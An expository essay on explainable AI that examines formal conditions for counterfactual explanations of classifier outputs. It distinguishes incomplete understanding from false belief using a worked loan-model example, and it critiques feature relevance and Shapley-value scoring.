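# Incomplete understanding and false beliefs as sources of confusion about a model's output, and what each requires of an explanation

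## Why people ask about an output, and what they may have wrong

A person who receives an unexpected output from a computer model may ask why the model returned it. Her understanding may be incomplete, so that what she knows about how the model works was not enough to predict the output, or she may have predicted a different output because she believes something false about the model. An explanation can fix incomplete understanding by supplying the missing fact, but someone with a false belief also has to give up that belief, and new information that is compatible with it won't make her do so.

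The preprint *Adequate and fair explanations* (Asher, Paul and Russell, 2020) turned this difference into formal conditions on explanations. It belongs to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people, and it draws on older philosophical work on why-questions. The 2021 conference paper restated the conditions with a limit on how far an explanation may move from the case in question. In 2022, Asher, Paul and Russell, joined by Lucas De Lara, kept the conditions unchanged and added more elaborate accounts of counterfactuals, built from causal models and the mathematics of transport between probability distributions.

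### A model, an applicant and a refusal

The models are classifiers, programs that sort each input into one of a fixed number of classes. The input is a list of features, such as an applicant's income or age, and the model is a function f from feature values to outputs. Asher and colleagues assume f is too complex or too opaque for anyone to work out its behaviour by inspecting it. It might be a neural network with many layers, or a program available only in compiled form.

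A loan model small enough to check by hand will serve as the example. It has three features: yearly income in thousands of euros, type of employment contract (permanent or temporary), and whether the applicant has a past default. Its rule is this:

> Approve if and only if there is no past default and either income is at least 100, or income is at least 50 and the contract is permanent.

Ada has an income of 50, a temporary contract and no past default. An income of 50 qualifies only with a permanent contract, so the model returns "refuse". A real bank's model would have many more features, and Ada could not see the rule.

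Ada's application is the focal case, x, the input whose output needs explaining. The actual output, y, is "refuse". If Ada thought she would get the loan, her expected output, y*, is "approve". Ada, who asks for the explanation, is the explainee, and whoever answers her is the explainer.

It is hard to assign meaning to the internal states of a deep network, and the person who asked may not understand even a partial account of them, so Asher and colleagues look instead at external explanations, which connect the features with the output. An external explanation can still be complete in a logical sense. Following Ignatiev and others, they define a complete explanation as a set of feature values that guarantees the output whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be removed without losing that guarantee. For Ada's refusal, the set is an income of 50 and a temporary contract.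 Neither is enough alone, since some applicants with an income of 50 get the loan and so do some with temporary contracts. Her clean record is not in the set, because she would still have been refused if she had defaulted before.

This is easy to take in with three features. But some applications have hundreds or thousands, and a full account of the model's behaviour may then be too long for anyone to grasp, or even to write down in readable form. Asher and colleagues therefore use counterfactuals, which are shorter because they leave much unstated.

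### Counterfactuals and the nearest input

A counterfactual states that the output would have been different if certain features had been different, as in "If your contract had been permanent, you would have got the loan." The usual account of when such a statement is true comes from the philosopher David Lewis (1973). He ordered possible worlds, which are complete ways that things might have been, by their similarity to the actual world. In his account, "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in all of the most similar worlds in which A holds.

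To apply this to a classifier, Asher and colleagues treat inputs as worlds and use a distance between inputs to measure their similarity. To test a counterfactual about Ada's application, we change what the if-clause requires, keep everything else as close as possible to how it was, and run the model on the result. With a permanent contract, an income of 50 and no default, the output is "approve", so the counterfactual about her contract is true. "If your income had been 80, you would have got the loan" is false, since 80 with a temporary contract still leads to a refusal.

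For explaining an output they want the smallest change that will do. Suppose that only a certain set of features may vary. An input x' then gives an explanatory counterfactual for x when three things hold:

1. x' differs from x only in features from that set.
2. f(x) = y and f(x') = y*, where y and y* are incompatible outputs.
3. No other input that satisfies 1 and 2 is closer to x than x' is.

If only income may vary, incomes of 100 and 150 both lead to approval, and the explanation should mention 100 because it is closer to Ada's. If only the contract may vary, the only alternative is a permanent contract, which leads to approval. If only the record of defaults may vary, no alternative leads to approval, because an applicant who differs from Ada only in having a past default is also refused.

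The third requirement needs some care when the possible changes involve different kinds of features. Whether a raise of 50,000 euros is a smaller change than a new contract depends on how distance is measured. If distance is the number of features that differ, the two changes are equal, because each alters one feature. If distance is the sum of the differences in value, the answer depends on how many euros a change of contract counts as, which the loan rule doesn't settle. Lewis's test avoids the comparison because each if-clause already specifies which feature to change, but software that searches for the single nearest input with a different output has to make it. Asher and colleagues also object to relying on such searches because the nearest alternative may be unrelated to what puzzled the person who asked.

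Counterfactuals carry an unstated "ceteris paribus" clause, the assumption that other things stay equal, so their logic differs from that of general rules. A rule that holds for everyone with an income of 100 must also hold for everyone with an income of 100 and a past default. A counterfactual, however, can stop holding when a condition is added. Ada would have got the loan with an income of 100, but not with an income of 100 and a past default. Both claims can be true because the nearest input with an income of 100 keeps her clean record. Asher and colleagues take such a series one step further. In their example, a higher income would qualify an applicant, adding a conviction for financial fraud would disqualify her, and she would qualify after all if a court also overturned the conviction and she received a medal.

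For the same reason, a counterfactual is local, meaning that it holds for one focal case and perhaps for no other. Another applicant might match Ada in everything except that he has a past default. "If your income had been 100, you would have got the loan" would then be true of Ada and false of him. An explainee who takes this explanation of Ada's case for a general policy of the bank will form a false belief.

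Computer security researchers also search for nearby inputs with different outputs. An adversarial perturbation of an image is usually defined as the smallest change that makes a classifier put the image into another class, and Asher and colleagues note that, with the right choice of distance, this is a counterfactual. The overlap is useful because efficient methods for finding perturbations already exist. The risk is that some perturbations make no sense as statements about loans or images. They correctly describe what the model does, but we typically learn little from them about what the model was meant to capture.

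### When a person asks why

Many counterfactuals are true of even a small model, but most are of no use to the particular person asking for an explanation. Asher and colleagues choose among them by considering why she asked. In their view, a person requires an explanation when her beliefs did not lead her to expect the output. If Ada had expected the bank to refuse her, she would not have needed to ask why, because beliefs that suffice to predict an output already contain an answer. Asher and colleagues call the mismatch between her beliefs and the output her "conundrum", or more plainly, her confusion. An explanation is adequate for her only if it removes this confusion.

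They cite two philosophers for this idea, Sylvain Bromberger and Peter Achinstein. Bromberger's 1962 paper, "An Approach to Explanation", belongs to a line of work that ties explanations to questions. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a long survey of what philosophy and psychology offer the field, summarises Bromberger's view that a why-question consists of the word "why" and a yes-or-no question, and presupposes a fact. "Why did the bank refuse me?" contains "Did the bank refuse me?" and presupposes that it did. Achinstein's *The Nature of Explanation* (1983) starts from the act of explaining and treats an explanation as its product. The philosopher Matti Sintonen describes this as a notable departure from a mainstream that had concentrated on the product. If explaining is something one person does for another, it makes sense to judge the result partly by what the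 other person needed.

According to Miller, research suggests that people tend to ask about events they find abnormal or unexpected from their own point of view. He also argues that why-questions are contrastive, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened rather than another. The alternative, which he calls the foil, is often the event they expected. Ada's full question would be why the bank refused her loan rather than approving it, so the output she expected is the foil.

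People also ask for explanations when nothing has surprised them. Miller lists curiosity as a primary reason. A loan officer who has seen a thousand refusals like Ada's may still wonder what produces them. Miller also mentions examination, as when a teacher asks students to explain something the teacher already knows.

The claim that someone who could predict an output already knows why it came about also faces a more principled difficulty. It resembles Carl Hempel's view that to explain an event is to show by argument that it "was to be expected in virtue of certain explanatory facts". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* sets out the standard objections to that view. One of them, which is a little awkward for Asher and colleagues, comes from Bromberger. The laws of the pendulum allow us to calculate the period from the length or the length from the period,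 but only the length explains the period. Similarly, a falling barometer is good evidence of a storm but doesn't explain it. Wesley Salmon argued that even a being with perfect knowledge of the future could lack scientific understanding, because it might have no idea what causes what.

Ada's case can show the same thing. Suppose the bank telephones successful applicants and writes to the others, and Ada knows this. When an envelope from the bank arrives, she can predict with certainty that it contains a refusal, but she has no idea why the bank refused her. Asher and colleagues allow in a footnote that someone who expected a refusal might want to know whether her beliefs matched the bank's reasons, but they regard this as a separate question and not a why-question. That reply does not seem to apply to Ada, who has no beliefs about the bank's reasons to compare.

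The natural fix is to count only the explainee's beliefs about which features lead the model to which outputs. The claim is then only that an unexpected output is one common reason people ask why, and the one where the explainer can learn something from what the explainee expected. The distinction between incomplete and false beliefs requires only this weaker claim.

### Beliefs that are too weak and beliefs that are wrong

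Asher and colleagues describe two reasons Ada might not have predicted that the bank would refuse her a loan. Her beliefs about the bank might have been too weak to imply a refusal, or they might have been mistaken and led her to conclude that she would get the loan.

The difference is easier to handle with a candidate set, G, which is not in their papers. G contains every function that Ada thinks the model might be, meaning every function that none of her beliefs rules out. If all the functions in G give the same output for her application, she expects that output. If the outputs differ, she has no settled expectation.

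Under incomplete understanding, the true function f is in G but the members of G disagree about the focal case, whereas under false belief, f is not in G. The table applies this distinction to five states of mind Ada might be in before she hears from the bank.

| What Ada believes | Outputs for Ada across G | Is f in G? | Her state |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows the rules on income and contract, but not whether a default matters | All "refuse" | Yes | No confusion |
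| Nobody with a temporary contract ever gets a loan | All "refuse" | No | A false belief, but no confusion |
| A default rules an applicant out; she does not know what income is enough, or whether the contract counts | Some "approve", some "refuse" | Yes | Incomplete understanding |
| The contract never counts; the minimum income is either 50 or 60, with no default | Some "approve", some "refuse" | No | False belief |
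| An income of 50 and no default is always enough | All "approve" | No | False belief |

In the first two rows, Ada predicts the output correctly, so she has no reason to ask about it, even though she doesn't fully understand the model. In one, she has a gap in her knowledge that doesn't affect her own case. In the other, she is right about her own refusal but wrong about the model, which approves applicants with temporary contracts once their income reaches 100. An explainer who waits for her to ask why won't discover that mistake.

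The two ways of distinguishing incomplete understanding from false belief give different results for the fourth row. Ada's beliefs there are too weak to predict the refusal, which suggests incomplete understanding, but one of them is also false. This matters because the refusal is evidence. Ada can use it to rule out every candidate rule that would have approved her, which leaves only the rule with a minimum of 60. She is then no longer puzzled, but she is still wrong about the contract. If she gets a raise to 60 and applies again on a temporary contract, the model will refuse her again.

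In the last row, the refusal contradicts every candidate she had. Ruling them all out would leave her with none, so she has to withdraw a belief, but she cannot determine which one from the refusal alone. Theories of belief revision deal with such choices.

The candidate set is an idealisation, and it fits somewhat less well when a person has never thought about a feature. An applicant who has never considered that a bank might look at her contract will probably expect approval at 50, just as she would if she believed that contracts did not count. Even she may find it hard to say whether she holds that false belief or has no belief on the matter.

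G also leaves out the function that the model was supposed to approximate, which Asher and colleagues mention and then set aside. For a loan, this function might be a sound judgement about who will repay. In the 2020 preprint, they describe the explainee as having this ideal function in mind and wondering why the model departs from it. A person can be mistaken about the ideal, about the model, or about how they differ. If Ada complains that a bank *ought* to lend to anyone with her income and record, she may already know what the model does, and a correct account of its rule will not answer her complaint.

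In the third row, Ada's beliefs are true but incomplete. Suppose she has narrowed G down to three functions, all of which require a clean record. One is the true rule, and the other two ignore the contract and set the minimum income at 50 and 60 respectively. The refusal eliminates the function with a minimum of 50, but it doesn't help her choose between the remaining two, since both return a refusal for her, though for different reasons. She could choose between them if she knew what the model returns for an applicant just like her but with a permanent contract.

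## The incompleteness condition: showing that an overlooked feature matters

Asher and colleagues' incompleteness condition (CI) applies when the explainee's understanding is incomplete. It requires the explanation to contain a case such as an applicant who is just like Ada but has a permanent contract.

To state it, we split the features into two groups. The group d1 contains the features that the explainee thinks the model uses, and d2 contains all the others. The focal case x is then a pair (x1, x2), where x1 gives her values for d1 and x2 gives her values for d2. CI applies when her confusion comes from believing that the features in d2 make no difference:

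> f(x1, x2) = f(x1, x2') for every possible x2'

An adequate explanation must then contain at least one changed case (x1, x2*) for which

> f(x1, x2) = y, but f(x1, x2*) = y*

The changed case differs from hers only in features she had not considered, and the model gives it the output she expected.

Suppose Ada believes that an income of 50 and no default are enough to get the loan. Then d1 contains her income and default record, and d2 contains only her contract. The contract's only other possible value is "permanent", and with that value the model returns "approve". The bank can therefore satisfy CI by telling her, "If your contract had been permanent, you would have got the loan."

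Other true counterfactuals would not show Ada that the contract matters. If the bank told her that she would have got the loan with an income of 100, she could conclude that the minimum income is higher than she thought and go on ignoring the contract. The model also approves an applicant with an income of 60 and a permanent contract, but Ada could attribute that approval to the extra 10,000 euros. When only the contract changes, she has nothing else to attribute the different outcome to.

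### Why one case is enough

The belief that d2 makes no difference covers every possible value of d2, so a single exception refutes it. An exception is a pair of cases that have the same d1 but different outputs. Ada already has one case, her own refusal, so the explainer only has to supply the other.

Showing that she was right would take much more work, because the explainer would have to check every combination of values for the features in d2. For Ada that means one check, but if she had overlooked twenty yes-or-no features, it would mean 1,048,575 checks.

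Asher and colleagues describe the explainee as believing that the model "only pays attention to" d1, which sounds like a belief about all applicants. Their formula is narrower, because it keeps her own values for d1 fixed. Ada could hold the belief in the formula and still think that contracts matter for people who earn less than 50. The counterfactual about her contract refutes both beliefs, because it shows that the contract matters in her case, which the broad belief also rules out.

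It doesn't show her *when* the contract matters. Under the loan rule, the contract matters only for applicants with no default and an income of at least 50 but below 100. The model refuses everyone with a lower income and approves everyone with a higher income and no default, whatever their contract.

When d2 contains several features, CI as written is a little too weak. Suppose the application form also asks which branch the applicant prefers, and the model ignores the answer. If Ada had overlooked both the branch and the contract, the bank could satisfy CI by telling her that she would have got the loan with a permanent contract and a different branch. She would learn that at least one of the two matters, but not which. Asher and colleagues also define a stricter kind of change, from which no feature can be removed without losing the new output. CI doesn't require this kind of change, and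 it probably should.

The changed case must also lie within a set distance of x. Asher and colleagues argue that beyond a certain distance, a counterfactual is about a different case rather than x. That distance depends on the explainee and on what the explainer believes about her. Consider an applicant with an income of 5, a temporary contract and no default, who thinks the bank looks only at defaults. Every case that leads to approval involves an income at least ten times his. Such a case refutes his belief, because one exception, however distant, refutes a universal claim. But if the distance limit excludes incomes that high, no explanation can satisfy CI for him.

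### Believing that a feature is irrelevant and having no view on it

Despite its name, the incompleteness condition describes someone with a false belief. Ada wrongly thinks that the contract makes no difference to an applicant with an income of 50 and no default. Every function she considers possible (the candidate set G) approves such an applicant with either contract, so G does not contain the true function f.

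Someone who is merely ignorant would have no view on whether the contract matters. Suppose Ben is such an applicant, and his application is identical to Ada's. His G includes f, and some of the functions in G use the contract while others don't.

We could tell Ada and Ben apart by asking them, before the bank replies, what the model would return for their application if the contract were permanent. Ada would predict approval, as she does for her actual contract, whereas Ben would say he couldn't tell. Research on explanations sometimes allows for both answers. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studies language models' explanations of their own outputs, formally describes a person's mental model and includes a value for inputs whose output she cannot infer. *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* (2025) has a separate definition for agents with false beliefs.

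Asher and colleagues might reply that their formula describes how the explainee makes predictions, whether or not she would say that contracts are irrelevant. That is reasonable for someone who has never thought about contracts and predicts as if they didn't count, but it doesn't cover Ben, who is aware that he doesn't know whether contracts matter.

The same counterfactual still helps both of them. The example again uses the true rule and the two rules that ignore the contract, one with a minimum income of 50 and the other with 60. The table covers Ada, Ben and another applicant, Eve, who submitted the same application. Eve is sure that the contract doesn't count but unsure about the minimum.

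| Explainee | G before the bank replies | G after the refusal | G after the counterfactual about the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | True rule, minimum 50, minimum 60 | True rule, minimum 60 | True rule |
| Eve | Minimum 50, minimum 60 | Minimum 60 | Empty |
| Ada | Minimum 50 | Empty | Empty |

Ben only has to cross out candidates, and the counterfactual lets him cross out the last wrong one. Eve thinks she has learned the rule from the refusal, but the counterfactual then contradicts it, because a minimum of 60 would exclude her even on a permanent contract.

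Ada has no candidate rules left even before she hears the counterfactual, so she has to give up a belief. She could keep ignoring the contract and raise the minimum to 60, which would put her in Eve's position. The counterfactual rules out this change and shows her which belief was wrong. It doesn't identify the true rule, because many other rules that use the contract would also fit what she now knows.

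So CI picks a suitable counterfactual for both ignorance and false belief, but it doesn't distinguish between them. It picks out the set of features the explainee was not taking into account, whatever her reason.

### How much one counterfactual can teach

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, use a construction much like the candidate set. They start with a class of functions that the model might belong to and keep those that agree with the observed output. From these, they keep the functions for which the same explanation would be valid. If this second step eliminates nothing, they call the explanation trivial. One of their examples is an explanation that repeats the output, which is faithful to the model but adds nothing to what the person already knew.

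Their account fits Ben better than Ada, because they assume that the true function belongs to the class from the start. The account doesn't cover someone like Ada, whose candidates all turn out to be wrong.

An explanation's value depends heavily on what the explainee already knows. Ben learned the whole rule from one counterfactual because he had only three candidate rules. Suppose instead that he knew nothing about the rule, and that applicants could only have incomes of 40, 50 or 100. There would be 12 possible applications and 4,096 possible rules for approving or refusing them. The refusal would reduce these to 2,048, and the counterfactual to 1,024. For each of the other ten applications, half of the remaining rules would approve it and half would refuse it, so Ben would be no better at predicting any of those decisions.

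Günther and colleagues prove related results for much larger classes. They count an explanation as informative only if the functions consistent with it form a less complex class than before, where complexity is how well a class can fit random labels. Counterfactual explanations are not informative in this sense if we know only that the function is differentiable (roughly, that it has no jumps or sharp corners), but they are if we also know a limit on how fast its value can change between nearby inputs. So although one counterfactual is always enough to refute a claim of independence, the explainee can learn about other applicants from it only by combining it with what they already knew.

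### Testing understanding on other applications

Once the bank has refused Ada's application, x, she can correctly say what the model returns for x even if she has no idea why. Every function consistent with the refusal returns the same output for x, so we can test whether an explanation has taught her anything only by asking her what the model returns for other inputs.

The same problem affected early experiments on explanations. In a test called forward simulation, researchers gave people an input and an explanation and asked them to predict the output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, pointed out that many explanations make this trivial because they reveal the output. LIME, for example, explains an output by approximating the model around one input with a simple linear model, and its explanations include a predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people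 on different inputs from the ones they explained. They also used counterfactual simulation, in which people see an input, its output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered version of the input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation to test explanations of language models.

For Ada, a fair test also has to leave out her application with a permanent contract, because the bank has just told her the model's output for it. A better test would be an applicant with an income of 60, a temporary contract and no default. The model refuses that applicant, but Ada would predict approval if she had only raised the minimum income to 60. An applicant with an income of 100 and a temporary contract would reveal a different error, the belief that the bank lends only to people with permanent contracts.

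### An oversight that doesn't account for the surprise

Carla has an income of 40, a temporary contract and no past default. She believes that an income of 40 with a clean record is enough, so the refusal surprises her. Like Ada, she has overlooked the contract. But a permanent contract wouldn't help her, since the model refuses everyone with an income below 50. Changing d2 alone can't produce the output she expected, so no explanation can satisfy CI for her.

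This doesn't make CI inconsistent, because the condition applies only if the confusion arises from the overlooked features. Asher and colleagues give no separate test for that, but their formula suggests one. An explainer can check whether changing only the overlooked features could produce the expected output. If it couldn't, the oversight isn't what kept the explainee from getting that output.

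In Carla's case, the belief in the formula is true. The model returns "refuse" for an applicant with an income of 40 and no default with either contract. Carla is right that the contract makes no difference to her application, and is wrong only about what the output will be. She needs to know about the minimum income, and the mistake condition covers correcting a wrong threshold.

Carla's oversight did contribute to her surprise in one sense, because she would have expected a refusal if she had known that the bank refuses everyone who has a temporary contract and earns less than 100. In this sense, the cause is the missing knowledge that would have led her to the right prediction. CI uses a different sense, in which the causes are the features that would have had to be different for the model to return what she predicted.

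I think the objection is much weaker once we consider what would happen if the bank told Carla only its rule for temporary contracts. She would no longer be surprised, but she could still believe that 40 is enough with a permanent contract. She might then spend a year finding a permanent job, apply again and be refused again.

The example also counts against the proposal in *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) to present the information most likely to surprise the user. Carla might well be more surprised to learn that contracts matter at all than to learn that the minimum is 50 rather than 40. But her income guarantees the refusal by itself, so learning about contracts would be less useful to her.

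### What people add to an explanation

Even a counterfactual about the right feature leaves much unstated. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* that such gaps are a general source of misunderstanding. Drawing on psychological research, they claim that people tend to understand a machine's behaviour by analogy with human behaviour. A full explanation would then cover what in the situation influenced the machine, how the machine represented it internally, and what would have happened in a contrasting case. It would also mention any outside causes that affected the result without affecting that representation. If any part is missing, the explainee may fill it in incorrectly.

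In one of their examples, a classifier labels a picture of a cat as a carnivore, and the explanation is that the model detected whiskers. A reader will probably assume that the cat's whiskers caused the detection. But the model might have mistaken long blades of grass for whiskers, in which case it would give the same output for pictures that contain similar grass and no whiskers. The explanation would then be correct but incomplete, and the reader's false belief would come from her own assumption.

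Jacovi and colleagues constructed such examples to illustrate what an imagined reader might conclude, so the examples don't show how often real readers draw such conclusions. User studies, including *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), with 200 participants, and *Explanation Navigator* (2026), suggest that the problem is real. The four kinds of explanation that Jacovi and colleagues analyse don't include the counterfactual statements that CI requires, but their argument seems to apply to those statements too.

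For example, suppose Ben had also considered a rule under which every borrower needs a permanent contract, an income of at least 50 and a clean record. Like the true rule, this one rejects his actual application but would approve it if he had a permanent contract. The counterfactual therefore leaves him with two candidate rules. If he recognises this, his understanding is still incomplete. But he may well take the bank's answer to mean that the bank *requires* permanent contracts, and drop the true rule without any evidence against it. Then f is no longer in his G, and his incomplete understanding has become a false belief.

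Ben might never find out that his belief is false. If his income later rises to 100 while his contract stays temporary, he won't apply because he expects a refusal, so he won't see the approval that would have corrected him. This is awkward for Jacovi and colleagues' definition of success, under which an explanation succeeds if the explainee's mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system don't contradict it. They accept that this depends on how thoroughly someone looks for contradictions, and Ben's false belief gives him a reason not to look.

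Their remedies are to state the missing parts explicitly and to let the explainee ask about further cases. Ben could ask what would happen if he earned 100 on his present contract, but he would first have to suspect that the answer might be "approve". The bank could also tell him, without being asked, that with an income of 100 he would have got the loan even on a temporary contract. That would show him that the rule he had settled on was wrong. The bank doesn't have to add this to satisfy CI, because the counterfactual about the permanent contract already does so.

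## The mistake condition: correcting a false belief about a feature

When an explainee's confusion comes from a false belief, Asher and colleagues apply the mistake condition (CM). It splits the features into the same two groups as the incompleteness condition (CI), d1 and d2. An adequate explanation must contain at least one changed case (x1*, x2) for which

> f(x1, x2) = y, but f(x1*, x2) = y*

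In CM, the features in d1 change and those in d2 keep their actual values, the reverse of CI. In CI, d1 contains the features that the explainee thinks the model uses, so CM seems to apply to someone who looks at the right features but is wrong about what the model does with them.

The formula leaves d2 as it was, but the sentence after it says that the change must resolve her confusion by "providing the values for the dimensions" d2 on which she is mistaken.

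This may be a misprint of d2 for d1. A more literal reading is that the explainer should tell her the actual values of d2, because she is wrong about her own application. Suppose Ada has a permanent contract, but the bank has recorded it as temporary. She could know the loan rule perfectly and still expect approval, and she would stop being puzzled once she learned what was on file. But Asher and colleagues introduce the two conditions by saying that the explainee is either mistaken about the model or understands it incompletely, and a mistake about the input fits neither description.

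Their own example also suggests a slip. A bank refuses a loan to a woman who earns 50,000 euros and tells her she would have got it with 100,000. According to Asher and colleagues, this suggests to her that she was wrong to think her salary was sufficient and that the correct level is 100,000. She was already thinking about income, and the bank's answer changes only that. The example matches the formula if d1 contains the features she is mistaken about.

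Even on this reading, CM is vaguer than CI, because it applies to any confusion based on a mistake, while the formula for CI specifies the belief that the explanation has to refute. CM works reasonably well when the mistake is a wrong threshold, but not when the explainee thinks a feature matters and it actually makes no difference.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Carla, who has an income of 40, a temporary contract and no past default, thought 40 was enough to get the loan. No explanation could satisfy CI for her, but the bank can satisfy CM by telling her she would have got the loan with an income of 100. An income of 50 would also be enough if she had a permanent contract, but CM keeps the contract fixed.

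Carla already knew from the refusal that an income of 40 wasn't enough for her, but she didn't know what to believe instead. She might have gone on believing that the minimum was 40 and decided that the bank also requires a permanent contract. The counterfactual rules this out, because if the bank required a permanent contract, no income would get her a loan on her present contract.

Carla still doesn't know exactly where the threshold is. She knows that the model refuses her at 40 and would approve her at 100, so the minimum could be anything above 40 and up to 100. She can conclude that the minimum is 100 only if she assumes that the bank named the smallest raise that would work, which CM doesn't require. The bank could also satisfy CM by mentioning an income of 150, if that is within the distance limit, and Carla might then think she needed 150.

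An even-if statement would help here. It describes a change to a feature that would not have changed the output, for example, "Even with an income of 99, you would not have got the loan." If incomes come in whole thousands and Carla assumes a single threshold, this statement and the counterfactual together leave 100 as the only possible threshold.

But 100 is the minimum only for temporary contracts. If Carla thinks it is the bank's general minimum, she has replaced one false belief about the threshold with another.

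### Giving credit to a feature that makes no difference

Cleo's application is the same as Ada's, with an income of 50, a temporary contract and no past default, except that she has a savings account. The application form asks about savings accounts, but the model ignores the answer. Cleo believes the account secures approval.

Cleo is mistaken about the account, so CM requires a change to the account alone that leads to approval, but no such change exists because the model refuses her with or without the account. Naming a value that produces the expected output can correct a false belief about a threshold, but a feature that the model ignores has no such value. CM therefore can't be satisfied for Cleo, even though a mistake caused her confusion.

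Adding income to the features she is mistaken about would not be enough to fix CM. We could add it because she thought that an income of 50 was enough for someone with an account, and the bank could then mention an income of 100. But she could still believe that she needs both an income of 100 and an account.

CI has the same weakness. Cleo has overlooked the contract, so the bank can satisfy CI by telling her that she would have got the loan with a permanent contract. She can accept this and conclude that the bank lends to people who have both an account and a permanent contract. The counterfactual keeps everything else the same, including her account, so she can still believe that having an account helps people get a loan.

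The bank therefore has to vary the account itself, in a case where she would get the loan. It can tell her, "If your contract had been permanent, you would have got the loan even without the account." Her new belief implies a refusal in that case, so she has to give it up. The statement "Even without the account, you would not have got the loan" is also true, but it doesn't contradict her new belief, which already implies a refusal for anyone with a temporary contract.

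She could still believe that the account helps other people, for example by making up for a low income if the applicant has a permanent contract and no default. The table shows which statements are compatible with each belief.

| What the bank tells Cleo | Belief: the bank requires an account and a permanent contract | Belief: an account makes up for a low income, given a permanent contract and no default | True rule: the account never matters |
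|---|---|---|---|
| With a permanent contract, you would have got the loan | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| Even without the account, you would not have got the loan | Compatible | Compatible | Compatible |
| With a permanent contract, you would have got the loan even without the account | Contradicted | Compatible | Compatible |
| The account makes no difference to any applicant | Contradicted | Contradicted | Compatible |

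To establish the last statement, the bank has to compare the outputs with and without an account for every kind of applicant. The loan rule distinguishes three income bands (below 50, from 50 up to 100, and 100 or more), two contracts and two default records, so there are 12 combinations to check.

That number applies only if the bank knows the income bands. If it couldn't see the rule, it would have to test each income separately, which would take 804 comparisons for whole thousands from 0 to 200.

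One exception was enough to correct Ada, but no single case can prove the true claim that Cleo's account makes no difference.

### Relevance to one output

The bank might instead try to show only that the account was irrelevant to Cleo's own refusal. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) defines relevance using abductive explanations, which are minimal sets of feature values that guarantee an output. Asher and colleagues call these complete explanations. A feature is relevant to an output if it belongs to at least one of these sets, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

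One of their examples is a model with four features, each either 0 or 1. It returns 1 if at least two of the first three features are 1, and it ignores the fourth. If all four are 1, any two of the first three guarantee the output. Each of the first three is therefore relevant but not necessary, and the fourth is irrelevant.

Cleo's refusal has the same single abductive explanation as Ada's, an income of 50 and a temporary contract. Her account is irrelevant to the refusal, but a feature can be irrelevant to one output and still affect others. Her clean record is also irrelevant here, even though a default strongly affects the decisions on other applicants.

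An abductive explanation amounts to a set of even-if statements, because the output stays the same whatever values the features it leaves out take. Cleo's explanation implies that the model would still have refused her without the account, with a past default, or with both changes. But as the table shows, she can learn that the account made no difference to her refusal and still keep her new belief.

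Explaining why she would have been approved with a permanent contract would be more useful. An applicant with an income of 50, a permanent contract and no default is always approved, with or without an account.

Deciding whether a feature is relevant can be hard because we may have to search through many sets of features. To test whether it is necessary, we only have to check whether the other features' values guarantee the output without it. Huang and colleagues report an efficient method for deciding relevance in decision trees. For monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class, they prove that the problem is NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case. For random forests and neural networks, they give only an upper limit on the difficulty, which is higher than the one for monotonic classifiers.

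These are worst-case results, and the algorithms that Huang and colleagues propose for two families of classifiers scaled well in their experiments. Even so, one abductive explanation that contains a feature is enough to prove the feature relevant, while proving it irrelevant requires showing that no abductive explanation contains it.

The definition is also less clear-cut when features depend on each other. Suppose the bank opens savings accounts only for people with no past default. An income of 100 and an account would then guarantee approval, although the model ignores the account. Cleo might have formed her belief by noticing that people with accounts often get loans.

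*Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring such constraints can lead to a very large number of redundant explanations. It proposes comparing explanations by their coverage, the set of cases each one explains. In the savings example, "an income of 100 and no default" covers everyone whom "an income of 100 and an account" covers, as well as people without accounts, so it is the better explanation, and it doesn't mention the account.

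### Why a score of zero may not show that a feature is irrelevant

Many explanation tools give each feature a score for its contribution to the output. If the account's score were 0, Cleo might reasonably conclude that the account didn't matter. One widely used tool, SHAP, approximates Shapley values, which were originally a way to divide a payoff among players in game theory.

We can calculate these values for Cleo's refusal. Suppose the three income bands are equally common, half of all applicants have a permanent contract, half have a past default, and all the features are independent. The model then approves a quarter of applicants. Among people who, like Cleo, have no past default, the approval rate rises to a half. Adding her temporary contract lowers it to a third, and then adding her income lowers it to zero. A feature's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all the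 orders in which we could add the features.

The resulting scores are −0.26 for her contract, −0.14 for her income, 0.15 for her clean record and 0 for her account. The account's score is right, but her clean record, which is irrelevant to the refusal, has a larger absolute score than her income, which is necessary for it.

A defender of Shapley values could fairly reply that they measure something different. Cleo's clean record did improve her chances compared with the average applicant, and the positive score reflects that. But this means the size of a score isn't a reliable guide to what would have changed the decision.

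Several papers have studied this kind of mismatch. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a decision tree in which an irrelevant feature has the largest absolute Shapley value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant feature can have a score of exactly 0, which is the most important result for Cleo.

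Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example with two features. In one version, the model returns 1 whenever feature 1 is present. When feature 1 is absent, it returns 1.5 if feature 2 is present and −0.5 if it isn't. The output to explain is 1, for an input with both features. Feature 1 guarantees this output by itself, and feature 2 is irrelevant to it.

The average output over all four possible inputs is 0.75. Adding feature 1 first raises the average by 0.25, to 1, but adding it after feature 2 lowers the average by 0.25, from 1.25 to 1. The two changes cancel out, so feature 1 gets a score of 0. Adding feature 2 first raises the average by 0.5, and adding it second changes nothing, so it gets a score of 0.25. Someone who took these scores as a measure of relevance would be wrong about both features.

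Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the use of average outputs, not Shapley values themselves, because the averages depend on what the model does for inputs very different from the one being explained. They propose giving a set of features the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't, and then calculating Shapley values as before. For Cleo's refusal, her income and contract would each get 0.5, and her clean record and account would get 0.

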